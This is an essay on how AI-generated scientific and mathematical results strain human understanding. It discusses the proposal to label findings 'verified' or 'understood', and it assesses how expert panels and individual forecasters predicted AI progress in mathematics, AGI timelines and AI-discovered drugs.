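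Explaining a prediction is harder when the model gives no argument for it. Researchers can build a simpler model afterwards to show what the original relies on. But *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even an accurate explanation of this kind describes the model, not the world. For example, the explanation might show that a model that predicts which compounds are antibiotics relies on a certain ring of atoms. To find out whether the ring kills the bacteria, chemists would have to remove it and test the compound again.

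*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) compares a possible future of science to chess, where grandmasters cannot always say why an engine prefers a move but trust it because it wins. Scientists might then need AI to explain theories as well as produce them. But a fluent explanation can make people feel they understand a theory when they don't. One way to check, based on the abilities Hills describes, is to take the AI away and ask the person to apply the idea to a new case.

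### Theorems as residue

In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, calls human understanding the product of mathematics, and theorems, proofs and counterexamples its "residue". "An oracle answers; a science explains", he writes. Universities and funders have long paid for the residue because they can count it. AI can now produce it cheaply, which exposes that nobody pays directly for understanding.

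Collas describes mathematics as a loop. Mathematicians use their understanding to decide where to look, looking produces theorems, and reading and teaching the theorems rebuilds the understanding in other people. AI speeds up the part that produces theorems. If nobody does the reading and teaching, a field can produce results faster while the people in it understand less. When OpenAI published its ten results in the summer, it included an account of the model's reasoning, but mathematicians had no human co-author to invite to a seminar and question.

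Terence Tao makes a similar point in an interview that Crooked Timber (2026) quotes, comparing the use of AI to taking a helicopter to the destination and missing the benefits of the journey. Collas also cites a review that found publicly funded research benefits the economy in six ways. Published knowledge is only one of them, and others include trained people and the ability to solve problems.

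The argument is persuasive about pure mathematics but doesn't carry over well to other fields. A patient with an infection wants the antibiotic and wouldn't regard it as a residue of the research. Some theorems also have practical uses, such as showing whether a code is secure. Collas still sees value in theorems, because they are how understanding passes from one person to another. He also thinks AI can help, because a student can now spend an afternoon testing an idea that might once have taken months to test. In August he saw no system that could choose which definitions were worth making, but he knew of nothing that would prevent one.

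De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so AI has not really proved the Riemann hypothesis. This is mostly a dispute about the word "proof". The hypothesis is true whatever people call the argument for it, and mathematicians still have to find out why it is true.

### Keeping track of what people understand

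Heidari and Mohseni would keep using such results but label them "verified" or "understood." A finding is verified when researchers have checked it by accepted methods, such as replication or a proof assistant. It is understood when people can also explain, defend and contest it. For now, the Riemann hypothesis would be labeled only as verified, while the quasi-Riemann hypothesis appears to qualify as understood.

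A paper that reports an AI's finding would have to state whether anyone can explain it, and later papers that rely on the finding would have to repeat that status. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in a way no one could explain, the many existing theorems that assume the hypothesis would each need a note. A false label is easier to catch than a false statement about AI use, because a colleague can ask the author for the explanation. But understanding comes in degrees, and two labels are too crude to show them. The label may also need to change over time. If only three people understand a proof and all of them retire, it should go back to being labeled unexplained.

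The labels cost little, but explaining the results would be expensive. Suppose an expert paid $100,000 a year needs one year to understand and explain each of the 372 families of results that OpenAI released in October. The total would be about $37 million, more than twice the low estimate of $15 million for the Navier–Stokes search. If AI could produce new theorems for $1,000 each, the same money would buy about 37,000 of them. Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent explaining results that already work can't be spent finding new ones. They still want funders to pay for the explanations and universities to give credit for them.

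Tao wants a similar change. McBurnett quotes him as saying that a result should eventually get "its right proof rather than its first proof", and that mathematicians should put more emphasis on digesting proofs and less on being first. A better proof would also make the result easier for other people to learn.

Even with generous funding, people would probably explain findings more slowly than AI produced them. If AI produced 1,000 verified findings a year in a field and experts explained 100, 9,000 would remain unexplained after ten years. Heidari and Mohseni would start with findings that many others depend on, that affect people's decisions, or whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse. A drug that millions of people take every day would be a high priority, while most new records in the degree–diameter table could wait for decades.

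## What forecasters expected and how they have done

The size of the backlog of unexplained results depends on how fast AI improves, and several groups have forecast this with dates and probabilities. The largest set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's members and first three surveys.

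### Who is on the panel

Those surveys included 339 experts: 119 staff of policy institutes, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies and 68 economists. Another 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public received the same questions. None of the expert groups consists of mathematicians, biologists or drug developers, though some panellists have such training. The experts answering a question about medicine are therefore usually experts on AI.

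People with links to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, made up 14% of those the institute invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of the leading AI companies were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents instead of 18%. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these imbalances, which hardly changed the main results.

Panellists give a probability for a yes-or-no event. For a quantity, they usually give the three values that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Most questions have written rules for deciding the outcome, and the institute pays prizes for accuracy. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

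### The forecasts about science

The second survey, on AI in science, ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the respondents included 277 experts.

| Forecast | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 | 10% | 3–20% |
| The same by the end of 2030 | 20% | 10–50% |
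| The same by the end of 2040 | 60% | 30–81% |
| Share of physics papers that are "AI-engaged" in 2030 | 25% | 15–50% |
| Share of materials science papers | 30% | 15–60% |
| Share of medical papers | 30% | 20–50% |
| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2027 | 1.6% | 0.5–4.1% |
| The same in 2030 | 5% | 2.2–10% |
| The same in 2040 | 25% | 10–50% |

A panellist with no opinion about AI could have reached similar numbers for the Millennium problems up to 2030. People had solved one of the seven in 25 years. If AI helped to solve them at that rate, with solutions arriving at random, the chance of at least one within t years would be

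1 − e^(−t/25)

which is 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. So the median expert expected AI to do about as well until 2030 as the whole of mathematics had done before it, and somewhat better afterwards.

Pessimists argued that these problems need new concepts and that language models could not supply them. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this kind of creative work "at all". Many optimists relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do it within a year and a half. His timing was off by only about two months, but the company that solved one was OpenAI.

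A paper counts as AI-engaged if its abstract contains any term from a list of AI keywords. In 2022, about 3% of papers in physics and medicine met this definition, as did 2% in materials science. Some panellists gave low forecasts because they expected AI to become too ordinary to mention, as computers are now. Stanford HAI uses a different definition, under which no natural science had a share above 8.8% in 2025. If physics was at or below that level, its share would have to grow by at least 23% a year to reach 25% in 2030. That is possible, but a correct forecast would show only that scientists write about AI more often.

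The drug forecasts are for the share of US sales of newly approved drugs that will come from drugs developed with significant use of AI methods that became available after 2022. Newly approved means approved in the same year or the year before. Superforecasters expected slightly less from AI than the experts did on most questions, but here they expected much more, with a median of 45% for 2040.

### What one surprise says about a forecaster

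OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year after the survey closed, settling a question that had been open for what OpenAI calls roughly 90 years. The usual way to score a forecast of this kind is the Brier score:

B = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability a person gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The median expert's forecasts score 0.81 for 2027 (10%), 0.64 for 2030 (20%) and 0.16 for 2040 (60%). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

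Even a good forecaster will sometimes get a score as bad as 0.81, because events with a true chance of 10% happen one time in ten. A forecaster who gives 10% to ten such events, one of which happens, scores 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times. The average is 0.09, far better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

The surprise is still some evidence against the first forecaster. Suppose a second forecaster had given the proof a 40% chance, four times the first forecaster's figure. The proof should then multiply the odds in the second forecaster's favour by four, so a reader who had thought the first forecaster four times as likely to be right should now consider them equally likely to be right. Five such surprises on unrelated questions would multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. But forecasts about AI are rarely unrelated. Someone who underestimates how fast models improve will be too low on mathematics,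 coding and revenue together, so those misses are much weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

A solution counts under the panel's rules only if there is a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute that somebody has found one. The Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem "has apparently been settled" and describes its process for evaluating solutions as deliberately unhurried. The Institute cannot award a prize until at least two years after publication. If the panel's organisers waited for the prize, the official answer for 2027 would be "no", and the 10% forecast would score 0.01. Many of the pessimists had given this delay as a reason for their low numbers, so their forecasts for 2027 are poor evidence of what they thought AI could do.

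Other forecasters were no more accurate. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. To count, the solution had to come from an AI working independently and appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

### Who underestimated AI

Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored a wider set of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public most underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The table combines some of Todd's figures with the panel's own.

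| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Median expert: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
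| Work done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not large by now | Not large |

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of Millennium standard was about 2054. Nine months later, LEAP's experts gave probabilities that imply a median of about 2037. The two groups answered different questions, but the gap suggests that opinion was moving quickly. Even 2037 was more than a decade too late. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, a forecast he now calls "woefully off".

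Todd gives two reasons for the errors in his early forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score grows at a steady percentage rate, it takes as long to rise from 10% to 20% as it took to rise from 2% to 4%, but someone who assumes linear growth would expect it to rise from 10% to only 12% in that time.

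Todd says the leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. This account understates how wrong some of them were. Elon Musk, for example, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025.

The review is convincing about benchmarks and revenue, and Todd reports the forecasts he got wrong. It offers little evidence about science outside mathematics, because hardly any forecasts about other fields can be checked yet. The table's one broad social forecast, that the economy would continue much as usual, was correct.

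### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's most disputed result came from its first survey, in which panellists read three descriptions of AI in 2030. Under slow progress, AI can review the literature as well as a capable doctoral student but rarely solves difficult problems, and breakthroughs still come from human-run laboratories. Under moderate progress, autonomous laboratories with human assistants make rapid but incremental advances. Under rapid progress, autonomous researchers fit years of work into days, weeks or months. The slow description resembles the routine-tool scenario, and the rapid one resembles the acceleration scenario.

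Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. But the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description at the end of 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, illustrates the difference with an election, in which a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote could have a 90% chance of winning.

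Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, 90% of the panel will say so, and if it doesn't, 15% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of votes is then

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%

This is almost exactly the published average, yet it comes from somebody who thinks rapid progress is unlikely. The blogger titotal works through similar cases in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and suspects that many panellists misread the three-and-a-half-page question. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and nobody can now tell how each panellist interpreted the question.

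The institute had corrected its report by early December 2025. Its researchers defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but a vote on the question can be counted, so forecasters can win prizes for predicting it accurately. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but also asking for a plain probability, as titotal suggested, would have taken panellists little time.

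Bouchard also objected that even the slow description assumed a great deal of progress, which could push every answer upwards. Wording can affect answers. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. But Bouchard also put the chance of the slow scenario arriving by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. That now looks far too low for the scenario's claims about research, which AI had already exceeded in mathematics by late 2026. The progress in mathematics doesn't show whether the scenario's household robots, which can load a dishwasher, will arrive by then.

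### How the panel changed its mind

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel again answered a question from its first survey about how important AI will be by 2040. On the scale used, 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, 8 is that of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is that of a millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among people who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their forecast by one point or less, while 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one.

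Panellists also estimated when a majority of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a system on sale that beats a strong professional at nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the professional's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Together, these estimates imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

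Experts expected the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, close to the year-end forecast. The autumn's proofs came after the survey, so the panel's views may now be quite different.

### Three forecasts for the next few years

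One of the boldest recent forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

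They think the decisive mechanism is AI speeding up its own development. Their main new evidence was METR's study of Anthropic. They also extrapolated several trends, including AI's "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, it will reach the required level between July and September 2027, even if automation brings no further acceleration. Extrapolating staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when restricted to cases that match METR's estimate.

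This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because most of them extend the same recent burst of progress at the same company. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates should be later. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and it acknowledged that its modelling might contain errors.

Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also forecast faster progress, in a post called "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development". Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had improved at mathematics. The forecast therefore depends on whether that ability carries over to decisions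 that no program can quickly score, such as which large training run is worth its cost.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", which Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil has long stressed bottlenecks, and in "The case for multi-decade AI timelines", a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, he argued that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as clever researchers, so adding artificial researchers may not be enough for a runaway loop. METR's study of Anthropic found no such bottleneck, which counts against his argument for now.

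Two of these forecasts are close enough to compare. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Erdil gives a 20% chance to something similar but allows an extra year. If no such system exists by the end of 2028, Erdil's forecast will get a Brier score of 0.04 (lower is better) and a 50% forecast will get 0.25. If one does exist, Erdil's will get 0.64 and the 50% forecast will still get 0.25.

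### Why medicine is a different test

A forecaster who predicted the Navier–Stokes proof may be no better than the rest of the panel at forecasting drug sales. Solving a Millennium problem takes only one successful attempt, however many fail. If an AI system makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. A share of drug sales, by contrast, depends on how a whole group of drugs performs, and each failed trial takes patients, money and years.

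Drugs are also slow to reach the market. The panel's background notes give average times of 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years for the three phases of human trials, plus 1.3 years for approval, or 10.5 years in all. At that pace, a drug that entered trials in January 2024 would reach patients in mid-2034. The forecast for 2030 therefore depends mostly on unusually fast drugs already in trials, which a forecaster can look up, so underestimating the AI models of 2026 would hardly affect the forecast.

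AI could greatly affect the drug forecast for 2040, but so could trial results and regulators. In a study of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished the first phase of trials by December 2023, 80–90% succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, the same as for other drugs. The sample is small and the methods were early, but the results suggest that AI had become good at finding compounds that people tolerate, while predicting which ones treat a disease had not become easier. A forecaster who was right about AI but misjudged second-phase results would still get the drug forecast wrong.

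Chance also matters more, because a few drugs account for much of the revenue. American regulators approve about 50 new drugs a year, so roughly 100 count towards each forecast. If these had total sales of $30 billion a year, a single AI-discovered drug with sales of $1.5 billion would be enough to reach the 5% that the median expert expects in 2030.
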